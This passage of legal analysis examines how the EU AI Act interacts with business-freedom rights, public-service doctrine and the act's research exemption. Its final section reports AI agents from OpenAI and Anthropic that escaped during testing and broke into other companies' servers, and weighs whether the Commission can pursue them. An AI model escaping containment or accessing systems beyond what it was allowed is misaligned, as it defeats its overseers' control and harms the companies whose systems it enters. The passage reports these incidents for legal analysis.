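A developer that objected to a fine or recall could invoke Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to conduct a business. (The treaty's Article 16, on data protection, is a separate provision.) The EU may limit this freedom by law if the limit respects the essence of the right and is proportionate. A proportionate measure must be capable of achieving its aim, go no further than necessary and not impose an excessive burden. This test is worded much more strictly than the one in *Lee Optical*, but the Court of Justice usually gives lawmakers wide discretion on complex economic and technical questions.

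In *Sky Österreich* (2013), a broadcaster had bought exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria. EU law required it to let a rival use short extracts in news programmes and to charge no more than the cost of providing access. The Court of Justice upheld the rule. Companies do sometimes win, as in *Scarlet Extended* (2011), where a Belgian court had ordered an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, indefinitely and at its own expense. The Court held that such an order did not fairly balance copyright against the provider's freedom to run its business.

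Lawmakers anticipated this kind of challenge when they amended the AI Act in July 2026 to ban systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defends the ban as a justified limit on business freedom and free expression. The ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people, and companies whose systems are not intended for this purpose need only have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

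A duty to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons should easily pass the proportionality test, since the danger is grave and large developers can afford the tests. Recalling a widely used model over a minor error in its documentation would probably fail, because a fine or a correction would be enough. Fines must also be proportionate. The Commission has to hear the developer before imposing one, and the Court can cancel, reduce or increase it.

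Developers have fewer grounds for trade secret objections under the AI Act than under California law. The act requires regulators to keep what they receive confidential, so a developer cannot withhold a document just because it is secret. The training summary is public, as in California, so xAI's arguments about AB 2013 would be most relevant to that requirement.

### The EU's own idea of public service

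The closest EU concept to a public utility is a "service of general economic interest", a service that a public authority wants people to have on terms the market might not offer, such as letter delivery to remote villages at the same price as in cities. The authority formally entrusts the task to a company, and Article 106 of the treaty then relaxes competition rules for that company as far as the task requires.

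In *Corbeau* (1993), a businessman in Liège started a delivery service despite Belgium's postal monopoly. The Court of Justice accepted that the post office might need protection from competition so that profits from busy routes could pay for unprofitable ones. But Belgium could not use the monopoly to keep out separate, specialised services that did not threaten the post office's finances.

The concept therefore serves almost the opposite purpose to "affected with a public interest", because European states mostly use it to protect a public service from EU competition law. A frontier developer would not acquire a public service task merely by becoming indispensable. But if Ireland paid a developer to supply a model to every school at a fixed price, the government might use the concept to defend the payment.

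The AI Act gives developers no such task and imposes no duty to serve or price controls. Even price controls would not necessarily need the concept. In *Vodafone* (2010), the Court upheld EU caps on what mobile companies charged customers for roaming calls. The EU had adopted those caps under its power to legislate for the internal market, which also supports the AI Act.

### The planned investigations and the research exemption

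The act may face its first serious test over the agents that escaped during testing in the summer of 2026. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission later sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on November 24. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies and how the developers have changed their risk assessments.

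In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

Both companies can argue that the act does not cover what happened. Article 2(8), in ETO AGORA's copy, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* also concludes that the act regulates only models on the EU market.

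According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading would get around the exemption, but the act offers little support for it, because placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers has not been supplied to anyone.

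Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The code also requires risk assessment throughout a model's life, including before release. If an escaped agent ran on a model that the company already sold in Europe, the exemption for testing before release would not protect the company. If the company released the model later, the Commission could ask whether its risk assessment had covered containment during testing. The act would be hardest to apply to a model that was never released, because the code cannot extend the act to models that the act excludes.

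The Commission might also argue that a developer puts a model into service when its own staff start using it. Pistillo finds this reading plausible but leaves the question open. The argument would be stronger for a model that already writes the company's software than for one still undergoing its first tests, which Pistillo would generally leave outside the act. But the definition also requires use "in the Union", and much of the work at these companies takes place in California.

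Timing could limit any fine. The duties on new models began in August 2025, but the article on fines did not apply until August 2, 2026, and both companies had disclosed their summer incidents by then. The companies could argue that the Commission may not fine them for conduct that predates the penalty. That argument would not apply to a failure to assess the risks of testing that continued after August 2.
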